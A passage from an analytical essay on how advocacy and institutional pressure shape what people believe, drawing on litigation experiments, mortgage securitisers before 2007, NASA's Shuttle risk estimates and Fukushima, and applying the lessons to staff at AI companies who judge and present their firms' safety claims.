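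The bias did not seem to grow with time. In one class the students had known their roles for five days, and the gap between the two sides was about the same. An earlier study of students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a case found a similar bias. Neither comparison randomized preparation time, and Spamann's estimates are imprecise, so the bias may still grow slowly. But both findings fit the debating result that 15 minutes of preparation was enough to produce the bias and an hour of debate added little.

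### What reduces the bias

Asking people to be objective does not seem to work. Just before students made their predictions, Spamann reminded some of them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. Only 51 of the advocates saw the reminder, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Babcock and Loewenstein had earlier told litigants about the bias, who then expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

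A short writing exercise worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own case before making their predictions.

| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
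| Legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These differences are large, but they come from only 49 pairs, of which nine failed to settle in one group and one in the other. Plaintiffs also read in their instructions that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants read the opposite. Some students may simply have adjusted their predictions to follow this hint. The earlier warnings failed, which suggests that the hint was not enough by itself, but confirming this would require a new experiment that tests the hint and the list separately.

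Another method is to break the prediction into parts. Spamann cites a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer, who asked people for the separate probabilities that go into a verdict, then showed them what those implied when combined. This eliminated the bias. Both successful methods, like most of the unsuccessful ones, have been tested only a few times, and none of the tests involved people defending their own employer.

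### Remembering what one said

People can also come to believe what they say without arguing for anything. In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes had participants read a description of a person whose behaviour was ambiguous, then describe him to someone who either liked or disliked him. They described him more kindly to listeners who liked him. When they later tried to recall the original text, their memories were biased in the same direction as their descriptions. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect.

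The effect depends on delivering the description. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) point out that it disappeared in the 1978 study when participants prepared for an audience but never produced the message. In Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins's *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, the audience also mattered, and participants' memories followed their messages more closely when they regarded the audience as a good authority. German participants showed the effect, for example, after addressing three Turkish listeners who all had the same opinion of the person. One explanation is that people use conversation to reach a shared view of the world, and adopt a listener's view more readily if it seems reliable.

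Expecting to pass on someone else's message may make its effects last. In four studies with 508 people, *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set* (1990) compared readers who expected to pass on a persuasive message with readers who did not. The first group held on to their changed attitudes more firmly two to five months later. That interval is much longer than the few minutes in the induced-compliance replication or the day or so in the debating study.

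### Staff who brief investors, regulators and recruits

An employee who presents a company's safety case to investors is assigned a side to argue, like a debater, but she has more reason to believe it. Debaters know that their side was assigned by chance, so the assignment isn't evidence about who is right. The employee knows that her company has results from internal tests she may not have seen, so she can reasonably treat its confidence as evidence. She also argues the same side every time, whereas debaters switch. Both differences suggest that her beliefs would shift further toward her side than a debater's would, but some of that shift would be justified.

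The audience matters too. Suppose two employees read the same mixed set of test results, and one presents them to investors who hope the safeguards are good while the other presents them to a regulator who doubts it. If the saying-is-believing effect carries over, the first will remember the results as better than they were and the second will remember them as worse. Speaking to recruits could shift an employee's memory either way, depending on whether enthusiasm for AI or fear of it drew them to the company. A company could check for the effect by asking both employees some months later what the tests had found. Many executives speak to all of these audiences in the same week, and Pinelli et al. (2022) note that very few studies have examined people who address more than one.

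Von Hippel and Trivers's theory points to a different group of staff, those with the most to gain from seeming sincere. A founder meeting investors before a share sale, or a manager trying to hire a researcher worried about AI, has to answer questions in person from people looking for signs of doubt. Someone writing a disclosure faces less of this pressure, though she still has to think up the arguments.

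It is hard to say how much any of this would change an estimate of catastrophic risk. The debaters' answers averaged between 50 and 60 percent, so most of them were probably unsure, and a shift of a few points made little difference to them. An engineer who puts the chance that a safeguard will fail disastrously at 2 percent cannot lower it by three or four points. She might halve it, which would matter a great deal, or leave it alone, but none of these experiments measured beliefs about an event that rare.

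The litigation experiments suggest some precautions. A company could ask new staff for a private estimate of how well its safeguards work before giving them anything to present. It could also have people with no stake in the message read the evidence first, although auditors paid by the company have their own conflicts of interest. The easiest precaution would be to have the drafters of a safety statement list the ways the safeguards could fail before judging whether the safeguards are adequate. In Babcock and colleagues' experiment, neither the opponent nor the judge saw the list, but a company's list could come out in a lawsuit, and drafters who know this may leave out the most serious weaknesses.

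## Mortgage securitisers who bought houses during the bubble

Participants in the persuasion experiments had little money at stake and usually only minutes or hours to form a belief. People who worked in American mortgage finance before the crash of 2007 had years to form their beliefs, and many risked their own wealth on them by buying houses.

Banks at the time bundled home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, a business called securitisation. It depended heavily on house prices, which doubled on average across 20 large American metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30 percent by 2011. Many people suspected afterwards that the sellers had seen the crash coming. The official inquiry wrote that "Alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and staff had derided mortgage securities as garbage in emails that emerged in lawsuits.

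*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this suspicion with property records. Someone who knows that prices will soon collapse should sell her spare home, or at least not buy another, whatever she tells customers at work. Nobody has to buy a second home to please an employer, so home purchases can expose insincerity as private emails do, and they cost more to fake.

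### What the property records showed

Cheng and colleagues drew names from the list of 1,760 people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, until they had 400 who worked with mortgages and could be traced. They deliberately included more people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. Most of the 400 were vice presidents or managing directors, who priced and traded the securities and so were well placed to notice trouble.

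There were two comparison groups of 400. One was made up of stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms and also had good years during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The other was made up of lawyers of similar age and location who did not practise property law. They served as a sample of well-off people in general.

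Cheng and colleagues used public records to identify the homes each person owned between 2000 and 2010. For each year, they divided the number of transactions of a given kind by the number of people who could have made one. To look for caution, they counted purchases of additional homes and moves to more expensive ones. They left out first homes because people often buy those when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they expect prices to do.

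| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an additional or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought an additional or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
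| Bought an additional or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The securitisers bought more houses than either comparison group in all three years, and they did not leave the housing market early. Only the 2005 gap with the analysts is clearly reliable after adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, and it is based on just a few dozen purchases.

In 2004 and 2005, securitisers in Southern California, where the bubble was biggest, made about 22 more of these purchases a year per 100 homeowners than the analysts there did. Around New York, the difference was 5.5. The Californian comparison covers only 52 people, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the difference is the opposite of what one would expect if the securitisers had seen the crash coming.

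Cheng and colleagues also calculated how each person would have done by keeping the homes they owned in 2000, and all three groups would have been better off. The securitisers' trades reduced their returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trades did, so the securitisers had not been buying into the bubble and selling at the top.

### Bonuses, tastes and loans

The securitisers may have bought more houses because they had more money. Among those whose mortgage applications Cheng and colleagues could find, the average stated income rose from $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. The analysts' rose by a smaller proportion, from $360,000 to $418,000. But a securitiser who expected a crash should also have expected her bonuses to disappear, and so bought a house that was cheap relative to her current income. Instead, the securitisers' average purchase rose from 3.2 to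 3.4 times income, and the analysts' from 2.9 to 3.1.

These income figures are rough, because they cover 73 securitisers and 45 analysts in the boom years and mortgage applications tend to understate pay in finance. The securitisers' home sales in 2007 and 2008 are more telling. They sold the homes they had bought during the boom much faster than the other groups did, apparently because so many of the sellers had lost their jobs. The securitisers seem to have expected their high pay to continue.

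A liking for houses, or for second homes as status symbols, is a weaker explanation for the securitisers' purchases. In 2000 and 2001 they bought additional or more expensive homes no more often than the analysts did. Their second homes were also more often flats than the analysts' were, and no farther away, so the securitisers probably rented many of them out.

The securitisers' borrowing gives little sign that they knew the danger and passed it on to their lenders. A buyer who puts down very little can walk away if the price collapses, but the securitisers typically borrowed about 80 percent of the price, much like the other groups. They also did not favour states where lenders find it hard to pursue a defaulter's other assets.

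The study still has two weaknesses. When Cheng and colleagues compared only securitisers and analysts at the same 19 firms, the securitisers bought reliably more in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007 but not in 2004–2005. The researchers also couldn't see people's other investments, so some securitisers may have bet against housing elsewhere, although this was difficult and expensive.

The average securitiser probably did not expect a nationwide crash, but she may still have distrusted what she sold. A trader could know that one bundle of loans was bad and still expect house prices to keep rising, so the emails about garbage are compatible with the purchases of second homes. Similarly, an AI engineer could be confident that AI will turn out well and still know that a particular safeguard is bad.

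Marginal Revolution's *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs* (2014) goes too far in taking the results as evidence against moral hazard, the tendency to take risks when someone else will bear the loss. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) blamed the bubble on financial firms that exploited what borrowers and investors did not know for short-term gain, and people can do that while believing that prices will rise. Cheng and colleagues think beliefs and incentives may have reinforced each other, and cite research on bank loan officers suggesting that badly designed pay can distort people's beliefs.

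### Which came first, the belief or the job?

The average securitiser was therefore probably sincere about house prices. It is much harder to tell whether selling mortgages made people optimistic or whether optimists were more likely to go into the business. Everyone in the sample was already in the business by early 2006, and nobody had recorded what they believed when they joined. Doubters may have avoided mortgage finance, or quit before the conference.

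The timing is slight evidence against the idea that optimists chose the job. If they had chosen it years earlier, they should already have been buying more homes in 2000, but the gap appeared in 2002, once the boom was under way. However, the business was growing, and some of the people on the 2006 list may have entered it around then. The securitisers had also watched prices rise year after year, so they may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the evidence available to them. Cheng and colleagues accept that even a rational reading of that evidence might not have revealed the bubble.

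The best hint that selling mattered comes from comparing the securitisers with each other. Of the 400, 161 worked for issuers, which created and sold the securities, and 239 for investors, which bought them. The issuers' staff lost about six percentage points more by trading homes than the investors' staff did. One would expect this if people came to believe their own sales pitch, and it contradicts the popular idea that the sellers knew more than the buyers.

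This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody assigned people to the two groups at random. The homes that issuers' staff already owned in 2000 also gained less in value, so the two groups probably lived in different places. Issuers may have hired more optimistic people or laid off more staff when the market fell. Cheng and colleagues also did not record who spoke to customers and who worked in a back office, the comparison that would matter most.

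### How denial can spread without anyone making a speech

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a sales pitch or selective hiring. In his model, people who share a stake in a project receive bad news about it, and each of them chooses, perhaps unconsciously, whether to face the news or deny it. Denial leads to worse decisions but makes waiting for the outcome more pleasant. It spreads when one person's denial makes the truth worse for everyone else.

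Suppose that Ana and Ben run a small mortgage business together.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | What one partner's work adds to the business | +10 in a good market, −10 in a bad one |
| α | Share of that result that falls on the partner who did the work | ½ (the other half falls on the other partner) |
| c | Cost of doing the work | 3 |
| q | Chance of a good market before any news arrives | 0.9 |
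| s | Weight a person puts on how the future looks while waiting for it | 0.7 |

Both partners now learn the market has turned bad. A partner who accepts the news stops working. One who denies it keeps working and goes back to thinking there is a 90 percent chance of a good market. Each partner's payoff is the actual result, minus the cost of any work, plus s times the result they expect while waiting. Bénabou also includes a cost of denial and a discount on future results, but neither is necessary here.

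If Ben denies the news, he keeps working and Ana loses 5 whatever she does. If she faces the news, her dread of that loss takes away another 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, for a total of −8.5. If she denies it too, she spends 3 on work and loses 10, half from her own work and half from Ben's. But while she waits she expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and that hope adds 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. Her total is −7.4, so she prefers denial. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so joint denial is an equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing course alone.

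If Ben faces the news instead, he stops working and there is nothing left to dread. Ana then gets 0 by facing it and −2.05 by denying it, so she faces it too. The same news can therefore lead both of them to face it or both to deny it, although both would be better off facing it.

If s falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, hope and dread matter less to Ana and Ben, and Ana prefers to face the news whatever Ben does.

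| Ana's payoff after bad news | Ben faces it | Ben denies it |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.7, Ana faces it | 0 | −8.5 |
| s = 0.7, Ana denies it | −2.05 | −7.4 |
| s = 0.5, Ana faces it | 0 | −7.5 |
| s = 0.5, Ana denies it | −3.75 | −9.0 |

Bénabou calls this mechanism Mutually Assured Delusion. It works in reverse when persisting still does some good in bad times, as when a losing football team keeps running. One player's false hope then improves the others' prospects, which makes the truth easier for them to face.

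The mechanism depends on people's results being affected by what others do. If Ana owned the whole business and bore all the results of her own work, she would get 0 by facing the news and −7.4 by denying it, even with s at 0.7. Bénabou expects denial to be most common in close groups that are hard to leave and face a small chance of disaster. He also expects it to spread from managers to staff more than from staff to managers, because staff can lose their jobs through a manager's delusions, while an overoptimistic clerk does the manager little harm. Staff therefore have much more reason to copy a manager's denial than a manager has to copy theirs.

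Worse news can make denial harder or easier to sustain. If each partner's work destroyed 20 in a bad market instead of 10, Ana would get −17 by facing the news and −18.1 by denying it alongside Ben, so their joint denial would break down. But Bénabou shows that a worse threat makes denial easier to sustain when each person's outcome depends enough on what the others do, or when good news seemed likely enough beforehand.

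The evidence that this happened in mortgage finance is thin. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such denial across a whole firm or market. He cited an early version of the housing study as showing that securitisers were slower to sell as prices fell, but in the published figures they sold slightly faster than the other groups from 2007 to 2009. He also noted that employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its stock until the last day, and lost their savings and their jobs. That fits the model, though loyalty could also explain it.

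Research he cites by Foote, Gerardi and Willen is more suggestive. They found that analysts at banks understood fairly well how mortgage securities would fare if house prices fell, but gave a fall a very low probability. Staff at an AI company could make the same error by accurately describing what would happen if a safeguard failed while greatly underestimating the chance of failure.

Bénabou's model doesn't include public messaging, so in it a cleaner and a head of communications with equally large shareholdings would be equally prone to denial. Self-persuasion should affect the head of communications more. An AI company could test this by comparing well-paid staff who never speak for it with spokespeople who own few shares. If the spokespeople were more confident in the safeguards, that would be evidence for self-persuasion, provided the company hadn't chosen them for their confidence.

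### What AI company staff could bet on

A study like Cheng and colleagues' would compare AI company staff with, say, engineers on similar pay at other technology firms. Researchers could look at whether the AI staff sell their shares, what preparations they make at home and which jobs they take, though all three are harder to interpret than buying a second home in 2005.

Whether employees keep their shares is a poor test of whether they believe in extinction risk, because extinction would also destroy the value of anything they could hold instead. Suppose an employee expects her shares to be worth $150 in five years if humanity survives, and the cash from selling them now to be worth $110. If she puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent, both expected values fall by a fifth, to $120 and $88, so the shares are still the better investment by the same proportion. A securitiser who sold her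 house in 2006, by contrast, still had the money after the crash.

Share sales could be better evidence of whether staff expect smaller disasters. If a safeguard failed badly enough to bring lawsuits or a government ban, the company's shares would fall while cash kept its value. An engineer who expected this should sell, so heavy selling by the people closest to the safeguards would be worrying. But staff at a publicly traded company can't legally trade on important information that the public lacks, so an engineer who had just discovered a serious flaw would have to keep their shares.

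People also sell shares for ordinary reasons. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that early staff and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares in five years, and notes that employees at private companies may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any. Anyone with most of their savings in one company also has good reason to sell some, however safe they think its products are. Anthropic's founders each sold about $280 million of shares when the company went public, and they have promised to give most of their wealth away. Dario Amodei's sale was only about 1.4 percent of his holding, by the figures in *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026).

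Keeping shares is equally ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues preferred homes to employers' shares as evidence of belief partly because loyalty affects what employees do with their shares. Someone who works at an AI company may also keep her shares because she thinks the technology will be enormously powerful, which is compatible with thinking it very dangerous.

An employee's personal preparations for disaster do nothing for her employer, so loyalty doesn't explain them. If she expects a disaster that people can survive, such as an attack on the power grid, she might store food or move out of the city, but she might also do this because she fears a pandemic or a war. If she expects extinction, she can buy almost nothing that would help. She could stop saving for retirement, but this would be ambiguous too, because a colleague who expects AI to make everyone rich could do the same.

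Career choices are the closest thing to a public record, but leaving, as Jacob Coxon did, is more informative than staying. A worried employee may still stay because the company pays her to or because she accepts the comparative claim.

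## NASA's estimates of Space Shuttle risk

The housing study used what securitisers bought as evidence of what they expected, because nobody had asked them to estimate the chance of a crash. People at NASA, the US space agency, did give explicit estimates of how likely the Space Shuttle was to fail. Those estimates became famous after the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

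By then NASA had spent years presenting the Shuttle to Congress and the public as routine transport. According to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), written by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board after NASA lost a second Shuttle, the agency began calling the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and President Reagan set a goal of "routine access to space" the same year. Members of Congress flew on it, and Challenger's last crew included the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe.

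People who knew the programme disagreed about whether its managers believed the label "operational". The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, thought the managers might have forgotten that the Shuttle was still experimental, partly because of "their own well-nurtured image of the program". Richard Truly, who ran NASA's space flight office when the Shuttle returned to service in 1988, said, "I don't think calling it operational fooled anybody within the program", but he thought it had misled the public.

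NASA's decision to give crews no means of escape after the test flights counts against Truly. NASA made that decision because it had concluded that by then "all unknowns would be resolved", in the words of the official report that Big Think quotes. But leaving out an escape system also saved weight and money, so this reasoning may have been an excuse.

### Where the estimates came from

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

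Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, estimated the Shuttle's risk of failure at close to 1 in 100. Feynman (1987) recalled in a lecture that Ullian had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosives so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling on a city. Ullian found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25, and he lowered that rate to allow for improvements since the early designs. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

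In a meeting about the Shuttle's main engines, Feynman also asked three engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident, then "minus epsilon" (a mathematician's term for a tiny amount), and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

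Feynman's appendix lists other estimates of the same risk.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers, who worked for the company that sold the engines, gave estimates much closer to management's than to those of the engineers at Marshall, so the split was not simply between engineers and managers.

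The figure of 1 in 100,000 was probably not a considered belief. Lovingood gave it reluctantly, in front of his staff, and he may have been repeating the official line. NASA had also stopped routinely calculating such figures. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), pessimistic estimates during the Apollo moon programme had put the agency off numerical risk analysis. One analysis gave Apollo less than a 5 percent chance of success, and the head of NASA feared that such numbers could do damage. Apollo's success then seemed to prove that NASA could manage without such estimates.

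Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had hardly communicated with their own engineers.

### How wrong they were

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, but the early flights were probably much more dangerous than the later ones. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to calculate retrospectively the risk at each stage. She found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents had exposed its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites her analysis as putting the risk at 1 in 12 on the first flight and about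 1 in 10 soon afterwards. A newspaper report quoted by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

If these figures are right, the managers were wrong by a factor of about 10,000 and the engineers by a factor of about 10. Benjamin and his co-authors calculate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time, so even careful analysts would have estimated around 1 in 50. Ordinary ignorance could therefore explain most of the engineers' error, but the managers' error is far too large to explain this way.

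They also could not have learned their figure from experience, because the Shuttle had flown safely only 24 times before Challenger was lost on the 25th flight.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

A run of 24 safe flights is almost as likely with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight as with 1 in 100,000, so it gave managers very little reason to prefer their figure to the engineers'. The run is some evidence against a risk of 1 in 10, so either NASA was lucky or the retrospective figures, which rely on knowing how both Shuttles were lost, are a little too high.

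### How a leaking joint became an acceptable risk

Challenger broke apart because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, and NASA had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept as normal something that violates their own standards. Vaughan summarises her explanation in *System Effects*, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) follows the decisions in more detail.

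The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, so the first erosion was a sign that the joint was not working as intended. Engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and recommended flying. That decision set a precedent. When erosion happened again, they took it as evidence that the joint was behaving as they now predicted. When the damage was somewhat worse, they had to widen their definition of acceptable damage only slightly, and each safe return seemed to confirm the new limit.

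In January 1985 a Shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad. Gas burned past the first ring in one joint and reached the second, the backup. Engineers were alarmed at first. But they put off collecting better data on temperature because the erosion of the first ring was within their previous experience, the second was undamaged, and such cold was unlikely to return to Florida.

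Officials then argued that the damage showed a margin of safety. The gas had eroded the ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and in tests a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. They called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. NASA marked the joint problem as closed in its tracking system in the month before Challenger's last launch.

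According to Vaughan, warnings that look obvious now were hard to recognise at the time. A flight with a damaged ring was often followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents seemed too unusual to recur, while others became so frequent that they looked normal. Everyone at the agency knew that the rings eroded, but senior managers depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. In the formal review before each flight, each higher level of management received a shorter version of the engineers' conclusions. Vaughan thinks managers sincerely believed the risk was acceptable and felt safer because they had followed the rules.

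### Finding out what one thinks

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick used the term sensemaking for the way members of an organisation build a shared account of what is happening, partly from what they have already said and done. In his view, people often discover what they think by hearing what they say. They act first, then look for an explanation that makes the action seem reasonable, and settle for one plausible enough to let them carry on.

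This resembles Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, but it can work without anyone changing their mind. Suppose an engineer has doubts about a joint but writes "acceptable risk" on a form so that a launch can go ahead. Two years later, her successor, unaware of her doubts, reads the phrase as a technical finding and bases his own analysis on it. The organisation now believes the risk is acceptable because of its own paperwork, although she never came to believe it and he never had to argue for it. The experiments on self-persuasion could not detect this, because they measured only the beliefs of the person who had spoken or written. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a team that treats the previous model's safety report as proof that a known weakness doesn't matter.

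Sensemaking is a weak explanation because it fits almost any outcome. The people who wrote the Shuttle's flight software worked for the same agency and heard the same public claims, yet Feynman found that their standards had not slipped. Sensemaking presumably happened there too, but a separate group had the job of challenging the result. It tested the software as a suspicious customer would and treated every error it found as serious.

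### Launch pressure and the night before Challenger

Other accounts are more critical of the managers. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and its contractor took growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time", and that an overambitious launch schedule had drained resources. According to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the commission also found that some managers tried to deal with potentially serious problems themselves instead of telling their superiors.

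The best evidence that managers knowingly took a risk comes from the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The temperature at launch would be 29°F. In a conference call with 34 participants, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers left the call to confer with their engineers. One manager, told to put on his "management hat", changed his mind. The managers then voted without the engineers, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. The engineers had only limited data on how cold affected rubber, and nobody could prove that the launch was unsafe, which had become the requirement for stopping it.

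The managers overrode a warning under pressure, but they may still have thought the launch was safe. NASA had stopped flights for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, so its managers would accept a delay when they considered a problem dangerous. If they had expected the shuttle to explode, putting members of Congress on it would also have been reckless, even from a selfish point of view. But engineers had written letters about the seals with phrases like "RED ALERT", so anyone who wanted to know about the danger could have found out. Feynman learned of it in one day of briefings at another NASA laboratory.

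Vaughan thinks the pressure worked mainly by changing what people regarded as acceptable, so that they rarely noticed they were trading safety for the schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with her and rejected Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because people who play that game know they might die. The board's agreement is not independent support, however, because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report.

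### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, created a new safety office and let engineers take part in every stage of the preflight review. It also publicly promised to treat the Shuttle as experimental. Its official estimate of the risk was now a believable 1 in 50. By 1998, after a decade without an accident, the estimate had fallen to 1 in 254, according to The New York Times (2005). William Readdy, a senior NASA official, testified in 2001 that the risk had fallen by "more than a factor of five", which roughly matches the drop in the official estimate.

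Unlike the figure of 1 in 100,000, this public claim matched what NASA's analysts had calculated, so Readdy probably believed it. But the claim was too optimistic. According to the retrospective figures, the risk fell by about 40 percent after the Challenger redesign, then rose by about 80 percent in the late 1990s, when a new method of applying insulating foam to the fuel tank caused more foam to break off and hit the Shuttle. Outsiders had been more cautious. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Shuttle was 98 percent reliable, NASA had an even chance of losing another one within 34 flights.

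Foam had hit the Shuttle from the beginning, although the design didn't allow for that either. NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter, and engineers repaired the heat-resistant tiles after each flight. In October 2002 an unusually large piece struck one of the boosters. Managers gave the incident a lower status than similar earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's next flight.

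In January 2003, foam hit Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for military images of the damage, but managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through "proper channels". For another, they wanted proof of a "mandatory need", which the engineers could not supply without the images. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, repeatedly said that foam was a maintenance issue. Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

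The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. The new safety office had no direct authority over the safety staff at each centre, and budget cuts had reduced their numbers. The belief that foam was harmless also seems to have been more widespread than the belief that the O-rings were safe, since the Board found no record of growing concern like the one the booster engineers had left. Days after the Columbia accident, the Shuttle's programme manager held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as the probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. This suggests that he believed it, since investigators were still at work and could have exposed any fears he had hidden.

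### What the public claims contributed

After 1986, NASA stopped describing the Shuttle as "operational", at least in the sense people apply to airliners, but it still drifted into accepting a known fault again. This is evidence against blaming the word for the pattern. The tight budget and the demand for regular flights remained, and they are the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect, because NASA gave up the word more than the idea and still planned as though it could launch on whatever date it set.

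The same pressures probably produced both the public claims and most of the managers' confidence. To win approval for the Shuttle in 1972, NASA had raised unrealistic hopes of cheap and frequent flights, and it needed managers who would keep to the resulting schedule. The moon landings had also convinced many staff that NASA was exceptionally good at its work. Because this belief predated the Shuttle, it did not come from promoting the program.

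Public claims could still have made the managers' judgement worse in two ways. Once NASA had promised Congress frequent flights, it had less time to investigate faults that had not yet caused an accident. Feynman also came to suspect that senior managers who had exaggerated to Congress avoided hearing about their engineers' difficulties, because they could then be "much more 'honest'" when they asked for money. He admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong, and that he had forgotten their reasons. If he was right, the managers could have misjudged the risk without talking themselves into it, because they stopped asking questions and their staff learned which answers were unwelcome.

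Showing that NASA's managers persuaded themselves by speaking publicly would require private estimates of Shuttle risk from before 1986, both from managers who had testified to Congress and from others of the same rank who had not. Nobody is known to have collected such estimates. An AI company could at least record each time someone reclassifies a failed safety test as acceptable, and check whether this happens more often after the company announces a release date.

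## Japan's nuclear industry and its claim of absolute safety

Japan's nuclear utilities had told people living near their reactors that a serious accident would not happen. That promise was harder to take back than NASA's description of the Shuttle as "operational", which NASA could drop after it lost one. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the Pacific coast sent a tsunami over Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water knocked out the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Investigators blamed a "safety myth", the idea that such an accident could not happen in Japan. But people can also act on an assurance they only half believe, because acting on their doubts would show that it was false.

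### What people near the plants heard

The frankest account of the messaging is TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). Critics had dismissed the company's first inquiry as self-justification, so it set up a task force to investigate again. According to the task force, TEPCO's public relations policy started from the premise that nuclear power is dangerous and needs controlling, but the company had decided not to volunteer specific risks. It told the public only that it had taken a series of safety measures and that nuclear power was therefore "on the whole safe". The task force thought this had "gradually created the myth of safety".

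Some staff went further than the policy. In 2001 the utilities began a campaign to bring a million visitors to nuclear plants, and many employees from other departments had to help reassure the visitors. TEPCO had prepared a script, but after the accident some of these employees said that "they regret having said it was absolutely safe". TEPCO did not report asking them whether they had believed it at the time. They may have, perhaps partly because they kept saying it, or they may have had doubts and said it anyway.

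To build nuclear plants, the utilities needed the consent of coastal towns in a country that remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As the Tokyo High Court noted in a 2025 judgment, the state had promoted nuclear power as national policy since 1955, and its 2010 energy plan called for at least 14 more reactors by 2030.

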